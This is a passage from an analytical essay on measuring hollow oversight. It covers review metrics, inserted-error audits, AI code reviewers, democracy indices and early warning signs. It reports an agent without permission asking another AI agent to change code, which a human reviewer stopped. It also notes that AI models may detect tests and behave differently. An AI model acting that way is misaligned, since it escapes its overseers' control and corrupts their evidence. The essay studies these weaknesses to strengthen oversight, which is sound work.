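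Niu thinks AI systems that find documents, summarise them and draft decisions could gain a similar position. An official who receives a polished draft can approve it in a minute but might need a day to reconstruct the file behind it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority algorithm marked families as likely fraudsters. Case officers could in theory clear them but found the label almost impossible to overcome.

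Niu also predicts that such systems make failures less visible to the public, and tests this with data on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether a public database recorded any AI incident in a country in a given year. The main predictor is a United Nations index of online government services, scored from 0 to 1. The estimated coefficient is −1.004, so a 0.1 increase in the index is associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

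That estimate is weak support for the theory. Its standard error is 0.498, and with only ten countries the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.1 to 0.1, which includes zero. The UN publishes the index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. A second model gives a clearer result but uses only six countries, because the other four either had an incident every year or never had one. Niu also reports that digital services do not predict the number of incidents once at least one has become public, but that calculation uses all 80 observations, including years with no incident.

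More fundamentally, the data don't measure what the theory is about. A government can put its tax forms online without letting AI choose what ministers read, and the database also includes failures of private products that no ministry handled. Niu accepts that countries with better digital services may simply be safer, since a government that solves problems and one that hides them would both have few recorded failures.

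The mechanism is still plausible and can be tested directly. Niu proposes that AI systems keep a log of the documents they found but left out. An auditor could then give a second official the complete file for a random sample of cases and count how often the decision changes. The same test would work for executives who decide whether to release a model after reading an AI-written summary.

### Four indicators of a working review

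*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Serious harm is rare and often comes to light late, so an observer also needs indicators that change sooner.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a weak review can look healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | Falls | Better tools point reviewers to the risky parts | Reviewers leave a page open without reading it |
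| Override rate | Falls | Authors make fewer mistakes | Reviewers reject trivial items |
| Backlog | Grows | A temporary rush of work | Reviewers clear the queue by skimming |
| Inserted errors caught | Falls | The errors have become harder to spot | Someone warns the reviewers or inserts easy errors |

The override rate is the most tempting of these because almost every review system already records it. But it depends on three things that an outsider usually can't see:

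override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of items with a serious fault, *d* is the share of faulty items that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of sound items that they reject. Very different values of *p*, *d* and *f* can produce the same approval rate. Each of the three teams below reviews 1,000 changes and approves 99 percent of them.

| Team | Faulty changes submitted | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | Faulty changes approved |
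|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers, careful authors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overloaded reviewers, careless authors | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Reviewers who reject at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

A 99 percent approval rate is compatible with both perfect review and no review. A rise from 97 to 99 percent is not much more informative, because either better submissions or tired reviewers could cause it.

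Minutes per item and backlog are best read together, because overloaded reviewers can either let the queue grow or spend less time on each item. In the earlier example, reviewers who spent 30 minutes on each change would leave 2,800 changes unread every day, while reviewers who spent less than four minutes would clear the queue. The long queue would be the better sign, since it means that nothing gets through without a proper check. In the survey that Kerner describes, 45 percent of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. That is mildly reassuring about oversight, because a review that approved everything immediately would not cause delays. For a government testing centre with a flat budget, such as CAISSI, the equivalent figures would be the number of models waiting and the staff days spent on each.

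### How many errors to insert

Inserting known errors is the only one of the four methods that measures *d* directly. Suppose an auditor slips 20 faulty changes into the queue and the reviewers catch 12. The measured detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few errors the 95 percent interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. If the true rate falls to 45 percent the next year, the reviewers will catch about nine of 20, and the interval will run from about 23 to 68 percent. An auditor comparing the two rounds would miss this decline more than four times out of five.

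The next table shows roughly how many errors each round needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline, at the usual 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Detection rate falls from 60 percent to | Errors needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 25 |
| 45 percent | 175 |
| 50 percent | 390 |

Small tests can reveal a collapse but not a modest decline. Anthropic's experiment was large enough to give an interval of about 12 to 16 percent around its 13.6 percent figure. A company that reviews thousands of changes a day could easily insert 175 errors over a year, but a board committee that considers ten releases a year could not. An observer would have to judge the committee by its record of challenges and changed decisions.

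An inserted-error test also makes the override rate more useful. Suppose reviewers reject 3 percent of all changes, catch 60 percent of inserted errors, and wrongly reject 1 percent of changes known to be sound. The formula then implies that about 34 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and that reviewers approve about 14 of those. But if the 60 percent came from only 20 inserted errors, the number of faulty changes approved could plausibly be from 5 to 37.

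These estimates assume that the inserted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Someone outside the review team should choose them, keep their difficulty constant from year to year, and make sure they can't do damage. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Chan and colleagues expect that tests involving sabotage of AI research will require companies to use a separate copy of their working environment, which makes the test more expensive and less realistic.

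### AI as the reviewer

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did not get worse during long sessions. In real use, among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which kind of approval to use and an AI model graded the harm.

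*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic now runs AI reviewers on nearly every change to its own code, and that the share of changes receiving substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 percent. A count of comments is open to the same objections as a count of overrides. Clinton provides a better measure, reporting that the company's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

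Whether AI reviewers close the gap depends partly on how much the review work grows. The human testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check missed 11 percent. If the number of dangerous commands grew eightfold, as the amount of code per engineer has at Anthropic, the automated check would miss about as many as the human testers did before the increase.

Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. If human and automated mistakes were unrelated, the testers should have refused about 16. People and the AI seem to have found some of the same commands hard to recognise as dangerous, so a second reviewer would have added less protection than the separate detection rates suggest.

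Several AI reviewers could have the same weakness, particularly if they run on the same model as the agent that wrote the code. Clinton says giving each reviewer a narrow task and its own context prevents shared blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 11 percent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1 percent of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 11 percent get past both. Anthropic's staff already test new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, so the company could record which faults several reviewers miss and publish the overlap.

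People at Anthropic therefore spend less time checking code and more time checking the systems that check it. In Laux's terms, many have gone from being able to change a decision before it takes effect to correcting it afterwards. Correcting it later is enough for a bug that someone can reverse the next day, but not for a leak of secret data. Clinton describes one case in which a check beforehand still mattered. An agent that investigated faults had no permission to change the company's code, so it asked another Claude agent over the office chat system to make the change. A human reviewer stopped the change.

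Caputo proposes a similar approach for public oversight. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI while the government was cutting their expert staff. He wants judges to defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems to a set standard, and to use AI themselves to examine records too long for any court to read. This could have helped Justice Stevens test the agency's assumptions. It would also make the auditors as important as the judges. If an auditor couldn't keep up, or the agency chose one for leniency, the AI systems would still lack effective review.

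All these arrangements need people who can still recognise a bad decision. The World Economic Forum's essay argues that reviewers keep this skill by doing the work themselves, which AI now does for them. A lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts may eventually stop noticing what a draft leaves out. The essay offers no measurements of this loss among people who review AI, but a company could measure it by giving reviewers an inserted-error test both with and without AI tools. If they kept catching 90 percent of errors with the tools while their unaided rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, the company would still find most errors, but its staff could no longer tell when the tools were wrong. The essay recommends that reviewers regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

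## How should the signs be scored and combined?

Some signs of hollow oversight are counts, such as how many days an evaluator had with a model before its release. Others need judgement, such as whether a director left for political reasons. Anyone who compares overseers has to decide how far to trust each kind of sign and how to combine them. Political scientists have argued over the same choices in measuring whether the world as a whole has become less democratic.

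### Counts against expert judgement

Much of the evidence for a global decline in democracy comes from *expert coding*, in which specialists rate a case on a fixed scale. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, usually has five to ten specialists answer each question about a country. For example, they rate whether an election was free and fair on a scale from 0 to 4, and well-informed people can easily differ by a point.

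Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for democratic decline in facts that need less judgement. They found that ruling parties lose elections about as often as they did in the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of the vote have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, tried to get around it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail for their work, but killings of journalists had declined since about 2008.

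Expert scores had meanwhile fallen modestly. Little and Meng suspect that part of the difference arises because experts, after years of headlines about democratic decline, judge the same conduct more harshly than before. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is always strict, but not for all experts becoming stricter together.

The rival explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods that would not show up in counts. Little and Meng doubt this because, if those methods worked, governments should be winning more elections. They concede that governments may have become both worse at governing and better at protecting themselves, and so lose as often as before. They also do not deny that particular countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic.

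Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), several of whom help run V-Dem, defend it in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They object that the counts set a very low bar. On one scale that Little and Meng used, five of the seven steps describe legislatures in which the opposition has no seats. A country reaches the top step if several parties win seats and the largest has less than 75 percent of them, so Hungary stayed there throughout Orbán's rule.

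Counts also involve more judgement than they seem to. In a respected dataset on elections, two coders agreed in 58 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the question. A measure that everyone applies identically can still be useless. For example, anyone can check whether a country has "Democratic" in its official name, but North Korea does, so the name is a poor test of democracy.

Knutsen and colleagues respond to the charge of pessimism by pointing out that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. This is fairly good evidence against a uniform bias. They also note that fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed their old ratings, but this is weaker evidence because an expert who has become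 stricter may never revisit those ratings.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict expert-based scores from 26 observable facts, mostly about elections. They trained it only on years before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic decline, and then used it to predict scores for 167 countries after 2000 from the facts alone.

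| Index (0 to 1) | Published score | Score predicted from facts |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Peaked at 0.531 in 2012, fell to 0.494 by 2022 | Peaked at 0.553 in 2017, fell to 0.542 by 2022 |
| Freedom House | Fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022 | Rose from 0.607 to 0.641 over the same years |

The facts therefore support a decline, but a later and smaller one than V-Dem reports. The gap is much larger for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, and it opened around the time Freedom House reworded its questions and increased its coders from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that the Freedom House index is probably unreliable for tracking change.

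Their model also scored several countries, including Hungary and Turkey, more favorably than V-Dem's experts did. Both governments took control of courts while elections continued, so the experts were probably right about them and the election facts were slow to reflect the decline.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the suspected bias on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Roughly half answered a question about democracy worldwide before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest did the reverse. On a scale from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement, those who answered the global question first rated their own country 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the rest. Chance could easily explain this difference, because the 95 percent interval for it runs from a drop of 0.11 to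 a rise of 0.02.

The same question did make experts gloomier about their country's restaurants, whose rating fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can rate their own subject without being swayed by a general mood. But the interval for democracy also includes a drop of 0.08, so the experiment doesn't show that the mood affects their ratings of democracy less than their ratings of restaurants. One survey question is also little exposure compared with ten years of news, and 88 percent of the experts already believed that democracy had declined worldwide.

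The study also compared the experts' opinions with their coding. In a simulation, experts as pessimistic about the world as the real ones would typically lower a country's scores by 0.03 over about a decade, whereas equally optimistic experts would raise them by 0.04. The authors consider this influence minor, and it is for a single country, but V-Dem's global average fell by only about 0.04 in ten years. The comparison is rough, since the two scales differ and the experts' pessimism about the world may come from what they saw at home. Still, it suggests that even a small bias could matter when the trend is small.

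### A small pool of experts

Counting powers, boards or meetings can't reveal when AI oversight has become hollow, because by definition these stay the same. Little and Meng's method suggests a better count. They asked whether incumbents lose elections, since most abuses aim to prevent such losses. The equivalent for AI is how often a company or ministry had to do something it had resisted. This count shares a weakness that Little and Meng conceded in theirs. If a company proposes more dangerous plans while its reviewers grow weaker, the number of refusals may not change.

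Judgement has to fill the gaps, and few people can supply it. V-Dem can draw on about 4,200 country experts, but most people who know an AI company's internal oversight well work there, used to work there, test its models under contract or work for a rival. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may rate the company too generously, and a researcher it dismissed may rate it too harshly.

Adding more experts would not remove an error they all share. Suppose each expert's rating is typically off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reasons particular to that expert, and all the ratings are off by a further 0.1 in the same direction because the experts read the same news. Averaging eight ratings reduces the typical individual error to about 0.07, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02, but the shared error stays at 0.1.

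Little and Meng propose that experts collect facts rather than give verdicts, for example the share of a country's media that the state owns. An AI expert could report when a safety committee last delayed a release and for how long, instead of rating its independence. Where a rating is unavoidable, the survey could include the same invented case each year. If experts gave it 0.6 one year and 0.5 the next, they would have become stricter, and an analyst could correct for that. Publishing each rating with the expert's industry ties but not their name would let others check whether experts with ties give higher scores. In a field this small, however, readers may guess who gave which rating.

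### What existing scores measure

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six governance arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Each receives one of four ratings, from "strong" to "failing", on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, ability to correct AI systems, protection of affected people from arbitrary power, allocation of authority to the right level, and resilience. Rost made all 36 ratings alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

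The ratings mix formal powers with practice, sometimes confusingly. The British institute is rated "failing" on the ability to correct AI systems because it can't compel a company to act. The companies' voluntary commitments get a higher rating, "strained", because companies can and sometimes do restrain themselves. Rost admits that a reviewer could justify "failing" there too. That rating would be better for detecting hollow oversight, since a company's choice to restrain itself is no evidence that anyone could force it to. The EU is rated "adequate" on resilience because the AI Act sets up many bodies, although most of them were not yet working.

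*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) by design scores only what a country's laws and policies provide on paper. Evaluators score 25 criteria in five categories from 1 to 5, citing the passage behind each score. They distinguish a provision that is absent from one they couldn't assess. Other scoring methods should do the same, because otherwise a secretive government would look the same as one with no rules. Nobody has yet applied the framework to a country's complete set of policies.

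Such a score records formal power well, but that focus means it can't show a loss of actual power. Even a formal loss would hardly affect the total. Institutional capacity is one of six criteria in a category that counts for a fifth of the overall score, so it makes up one-thirtieth of that score. If it fell from 5 to 1, the total would drop by only 0.13. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore advise readers to start with the category results. They also describe a broader survey, the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence on whether governments carry out their policies.

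A pilot index of 27 countries estimates how vulnerable each is to democratic erosion that AI makes worse. It combines five risks, including economic inequality and polarisation, into scores that run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The index measures the conditions around oversight, not the written rules or how they are practised. A high score might be a reason to expect overseers to survive political pressure, but it would not show whether a particular overseer had.

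The best-known scoring of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In its July edition, outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. The grades draw on both what companies write and what they do. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the previous edition also used a survey that companies filled in themselves. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in actual use.

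Because the institute repeats its ratings, its index could show a decline over time, but the overall grades can hide one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Yet only OpenAI's overall grade fell from the previous edition. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and Meta's rose from D to D+. A company can also receive the top grade despite serious criticism on a particular point. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the panel singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

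| Scoring | Text or practice? | How it combines scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rost's six arrangements | Both, sometimes within one rating | Keeps the six ratings separate |
| Prabhakar and colleagues' framework | Text | Weighted arithmetic mean, with category results shown |
| Pilot index of 27 countries | Neither, since it measures surrounding conditions | Arithmetic mean |
| AI Safety Index | Both, partly from companies' own answers | Overall grade, with six domain grades shown |

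### When every part is normal

In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Scheppele objects to scoring institutions one by one. She argues that a government can borrow each of its rules from a respectable democracy and still build a system in which nobody can stop it, much as Frankenstein made a monster from ordinary body parts. An assessor using a checklist would approve each rule and therefore approve the whole system.

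Hungary's Constitutional Court fits her description. Many parliaments give parties committee seats in proportion to their size. Germany elects its constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, and Italy's constitutional court has 15 judges. In Hungary, the same three arrangements together gave Fidesz control of the court.

The same rule can even have opposite effects in different places. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of term limits, which Rafael Correa removed in Ecuador to seek a third term and Erdoğan adopted in Turkey as he centralised power. A checklist that gave credit for term limits would lower Ecuador's score and raise Turkey's.

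OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee raises a similar problem. Foundations often let directors choose their successors, boards commonly appoint committees from among their members, and related organisations often share directors. At OpenAI, these ordinary arrangements together produced the overlap between its two boards that leaves the committee exposed. A list of who holds each power would show this, but scores for the three arrangements would not.

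An observer can also trace a test case by choosing a decision that the overseen party would hate, such as a three-month delay to a major model, and working out who would see the evidence, who would decide, and who could reverse the decision or replace the people who made it. In Hungary in 2012, this exercise would have shown that if the court struck down a law, parliament could write it into the constitution. The exercise takes imagination, though, and a determined critic can make almost any institution look terrible. Two people should therefore agree on what a healthy result would look like, then trace the same case separately.

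### Averages and weakest links

Someone who still wants a single number has to choose a formula, and that choice can matter more than the data. Suppose an outside evaluator scores 0.9 for access to models, 0.8 for staff, 0.9 for freedom to publish and 0.9 for the security of its contract. But the company rarely acts on the evaluator's findings, so the evaluator scores only 0.2 for effect, down from 0.9 a year earlier. Its other scores haven't changed.

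| Formula | A year earlier | Now | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.88 | 0.74 | One strength can fully replace another, or the scores are imperfect measures of the same thing |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.65 | One strength can partly make up for another, but not for a complete lack of it |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.20 | Every condition is necessary |

The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five. It would suit five surveys of whether staff dared to object, because their errors would partly cancel out. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. It would suit the scores for access and staff, since a larger team can get more out of limited access but can do nothing without any access.

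Using the lowest score as the overall score matches the definition of hollow oversight most closely, because an evaluator whose findings change nothing has no actual power, however good its access and staff are. Rost likewise treats the six dimensions as necessary conditions and doesn't average them. On the AI Safety Index, Anthropic scores 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28, but both companies get their lowest domain grade, a D+, in existential safety.

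The minimum is also the formula most sensitive to measurement error. If all five true scores were 0.8 and each measurement was typically off by 0.1, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.8 on average, but the lowest score would average about 0.68. A healthy overseer would look weaker than it is, and more so with each condition added. A sensible compromise is to average several measures of each condition and then take the minimum across the few necessary conditions.

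V-Dem hedges differently. According to Knutsen and colleagues, its electoral index averages one index that adds its components and another that multiplies them. With equal weights, the evaluator would get 0.74 by averaging and 0.12 by multiplying, or 0.43 overall. Such choices also affect rankings in the pilot index of 27 countries, where New Zealand is tenth with the arithmetic mean but 19th with the geometric mean because of its weak score for polarisation.

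When each score is the share of cases in which a step succeeds, out of those that reached it, multiplying the scores gives the share in which every step succeeds. Suppose reviewers notice 90 percent of dangerous plans, object to 80 percent of those they notice, and get the company to change course after 20 percent of their objections. Oversight stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 14 percent, of dangerous plans. The arithmetic mean of the three figures is 63 percent, which doesn't measure how often oversight works. These shares are hard to measure, but a company that keeps a record of objections could at least calculate the last one.

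Whatever the formula, the separate scores should appear beside the total. A legislator who sees the total fall from 0.88 to 0.74 can tell that something is wrong, and can tell where to look if they also see that the score for effect fell from 0.9 to 0.2.

### What happens once people watch the signs

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger apply this to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology). One of their examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI model can learn to detect a test and behave differently without anyone intending it. Rost concludes that disclosure works as a remedy only while the party being overseen doesn't adapt to it.

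People who read about a measure can learn how to defeat it. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud based on unnatural patterns in the digits of reported results. Once researchers had discussed the test in public, officials who invented results could randomise the digits to pass it. A company or ministry that knew the signs of hollow oversight could similarly alter them, even without lying.

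The essay recommends several measures that constrain one another, so that faking one makes another worse. For oversight, pairs like these could work:

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Second measure that would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| How long the head stays in office | Keep an obedient head | Share of unfavourable findings published |
| Number of reports published | Publish more on harmless subjects | Share of completed tests published, by developer |
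| Number of enforcement actions | Fine small firms for trivial breaches | Share of serious incidents that led to action |
| Inserted errors caught | Insert easier errors | Serious faults found later in approved work |

The fourth pair is probably the hardest to fake for long, because customers and outside researchers find many of the faults. The first pair is easier to fake, since the same obedient head could avoid making unfavourable findings at all.

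Random checks also make cheating harder. Suppose an observer tracks twelve measures and each year picks three at random for a thorough audit. A company that fakes one measure has a 75 percent chance of escaping notice that year. If it fakes four, the chance falls to about 25 percent. Keeping some measures secret would make cheating harder still, but the company could not then dispute a mistaken score, so it is fairer to publish the full list and keep secret only which measures will be audited.

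Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also want evaluators with different incentives and an expiry date for every major evaluation framework. An academic, a rival company and an insurer are unlikely to share the same reason for leniency. Expiry dates are a harder choice here, because a decline is visible only against a baseline, and a new measure has none. Freedom House's changes around 2006 illustrate this problem. An observer could avoid it by running the old and new measures side by side for a year or two. The overseen party should have no say in which measures expire, because otherwise it could retire those that had begun to embarrass it.

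The essay seems too pessimistic in treating decay as inevitable under enough pressure even for measures that are easier to satisfy honestly than to fake. A company can easily invent a hundred internal objections, but it can't easily pretend to have delayed a product that its customers are already using. Observers can also look for decay. The essay's warning signs include sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best performers, and gains on a test that don't appear in real outcomes. If reviewers catch 95 percent of inserted errors, up from 60 percent, while serious faults in approved work become more common, the inserted errors most likely no longer resemble the real ones.

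## Which signs come early, and how often would they mislead?

Even a measure that nobody has faked can change too late to be useful, or for a harmless reason. An *early sign* appears before an oversight body loses its actual power, while someone can still correct the problem. A *false alarm* is a sign that appears although the body keeps its power. AI oversight is too new to show how common either is. The best available evidence comes from political scientists, who have compared a century of democratic declines across countries and checked experts' forecasts against what happened.

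### The order of decline

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied 69 completed episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, using 31 of V-Dem's indicators. Seven describe checks by other state institutions (such as courts and legislatures), 13 describe the media and civil society, and 11 describe elections and parties.

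Their method, which comes from evolutionary biology, compares the indicators two at a time:

1. They put all the indicators on the same scale, from 0 to 4.
2. They list each combination of scores that a country passed through during its decline, counting a combination once even if it lasted several years.
3. For each pair of indicators, they check whether one scored higher in more than half of these combinations. If voting rights scored higher than legislative investigations, they infer that voting rights declined later.
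4. After comparing all 465 pairs, they take the number of indicators that declined later than a given one and subtract the number that declined earlier. A high result means an early decline.

When democracies declined, checks on the government by other state institutions tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and finally elections. Sato and colleagues had expected governments to start with the media and civil liberties, as political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 work suggested. That expectation was more accurate for countries with long experience of democracy, perhaps because their courts and legislatures were harder to attack. In declines since 1994, courts and legislatures weakened earlier than in previous periods, and the media and civil society weakened later.

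Oversight of the executive, the legislature's willingness to investigate it, and the autonomy of the election commission all declined earlier in countries where democracy broke down than in those where it survived. Sato and colleagues suggest that an early loss of any of these may be an important warning.

That suggestion rests on thin evidence, because 62 of the 69 episodes ended in breakdown and only seven in survival. A sign chosen at random would have preceded a breakdown 90 percent of the time. The order of decline was also much the same in both groups. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), a revised version covering 63 episodes, calls the two sequences "remarkably similar", and its abstract does not list the three warning signs among the main findings.

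The method also infers timing from the level of each score. If a country's ombudsman score fell from 2 to 1 in the same year that its voting rights score fell from 4 to 3, the method would place the decline in voting rights later because voting rights scored higher throughout. The method also ignores how long each combination of scores lasted, so "early" could mean a month or ten years before the next loss. In Hungary, 34 months passed between the new nomination rule and the court's change of majority, but that is a single case.

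The study's most serious limit for anyone looking for warning signs is that it covers only countries that declined. Suppose legislative investigations weakened early in 60 declining countries, and also weakened 240 times in countries where nothing worse followed. The sign would have come first in nearly every decline, but four out of five of its appearances would have been false alarms.

### A contrary finding

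In *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, Wunsch and Blanchard (2022) included stable countries as well. They followed 79 countries up to 2020, all of which had become democratic in 1974 or later. For each year, they classified each country's elections, its media and civil society, and its courts and parliament as strong, weak or under attack. They then calculated how many changes it would take to turn one country's history into another's, and grouped countries with similar histories.

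The analysis produced eight groups and found "no universal template". Thirty-five countries were stable, although many of them had never developed strong safeguards. In the others, governments most often put pressure on the media and civil society first. Courts and parliaments lasted longer, and where governments dismantled them, democracy usually failed altogether.

An early sign can mislead. In eight countries, none of them in Europe, the media and civil society weakened while elections, courts and parliaments stayed reasonably strong. Wunsch and Blanchard call this pattern a potential early warning, but by 2020 the wider decline had not followed. In Serbia, the safeguards declined almost simultaneously from 2012, so a decline in one would have given little warning of the others.

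Wunsch and Blanchard disagree with Sato and colleagues partly because the two teams studied different countries. Sato and colleagues' sample goes back to 1900 and contains only substantial declines, while Wunsch and Blanchard also include mild ones. But the teams differ even about recent decades, and both rely on V-Dem's experts, so the way they turn scores into an order of decline probably matters too. They agree that the quality of elections usually declines late. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds freedom of expression getting worse in 44 countries in 2025 and the quality of elections in only 22, but a count for one year doesn't show which declined first in any country.

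In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg compared the average 2013 scores of countries that Freedom House later moved to a less free category with those of countries that it didn't. The countries that declined had started with a weaker rule of law and less open debate. Their election scores gave little warning, and none among countries that were only partly free in 2013. But we can't tell from a difference between averages how often a low score was a false alarm. The comparison also relies on Freedom House's ratings to identify decline, and Weitzel and colleagues found those ratings unreliable for tracking change.

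### Matching countries that did not decline

*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (Van Lit, 2026) is the most direct attempt to add the missing comparison. It examines 50 episodes since 1990 in which an elected government weakened democracy. For each one, an algorithm searches the same region for a democracy that had very similar institutions for two years but did not go on to decline. The study repeats this search 21 times, each time letting one institution differ and keeping related ones as similar as possible. To test the effect of legislative investigations, for example, it pairs Hungary in 2004–05 with Albania in 2013–14.

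Neither strong courts nor any other formal institution reliably helped countries stay democratic. Only lower ideological polarisation did, and its effect held in all six versions of the statistical model.

Even that result is tentative. Its p-values were about 0.02 to 0.03, and the six versions used the same matched countries, so they don't confirm it independently. If none of the 21 factors had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 47 percent chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The samples were also small, with 28 matched episodes in one comparison and 48 in another, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of courts. Van Lit warns against treating the lack of evidence as proof that institutions don't matter. The matches were worst for executive oversight, one of the three warning signs that Sato and colleagues proposed. Only 13 of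 its 41 matches met the study's own standard for closeness.

The study also examines whether strong institutions prevent decline, which is a different question from whether their weakening warns of it. A strong ombudsman might fail to stop a determined government, but the ombudsman's dismissal could still be a reliable sign of what the government plans next.

None of this gives AI oversight a timetable, since AI overseers need not weaken in any fixed order.

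### How well do experts forecast decline?

Forecasts can be checked against events, which makes their errors easier to measure. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks experts to estimate the likelihood of threats to American democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little and the group examined 69 harmful events whose outcomes were known. Experts gave the events a 45 percent chance on average, but only 22 percent of them happened. In October 2024 the gap was wider, at 44 percent against 11 percent.

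| Chance that an expert gave an event | How often such events happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 40 to 50 percent | Less than 25 percent |
| Over 90 percent | 61 percent |

The group as a whole did much better. Events received 254 forecasts on average, and the median (the middle forecast) separated likely events from unlikely ones quite well. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent happened, compared with roughly one of the 13 in between and 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent. Someone who raised the alarm whenever the median passed 50 percent would therefore have been right about half the time. Waiting until it passed 75 percent would have made the alarm right 81 percent of the time, but would have missed about two of the 15 events that happened. The 81 percent figure would probably be lower for a new set of events, because it is easier to choose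 a good threshold after seeing the results.

Little also scores the forecasts by their squared error. If an expert gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the error is 0.7², or 0.49. A perfect forecaster averages zero, and someone who always answers 50 percent averages 0.25.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
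| Group median | 0.17 |
| Group median, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

Giving every event a 22 percent chance is a harder baseline to beat, with an error of about 0.17. Individual experts did worse, the unadjusted median matched it, and only the adjusted forecasts were clearly better. Nobody could have known the 22 percent figure in advance, but Little seems to have estimated the adjustment from the same 69 events too, so its accuracy on new events is uncertain.

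The adjustment can be large. It cut the forecast chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70 to 41 percent. The adjustment could be too strong if conditions have worsened since the years it was based on. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 erosion events tracked for 2025 and 2026 (30 percent) had happened by July 2026, with months still to go, although the list of events is different.

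Human and AI forecasters disagree about how far American democracy will decline. In July, experts rated it at 60 out of 100. Human forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while two AI forecasters expected 56. Forecasters can also be too optimistic. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, admits that a forecast begun in 2007 overestimated how many countries would become freer over the following decade.

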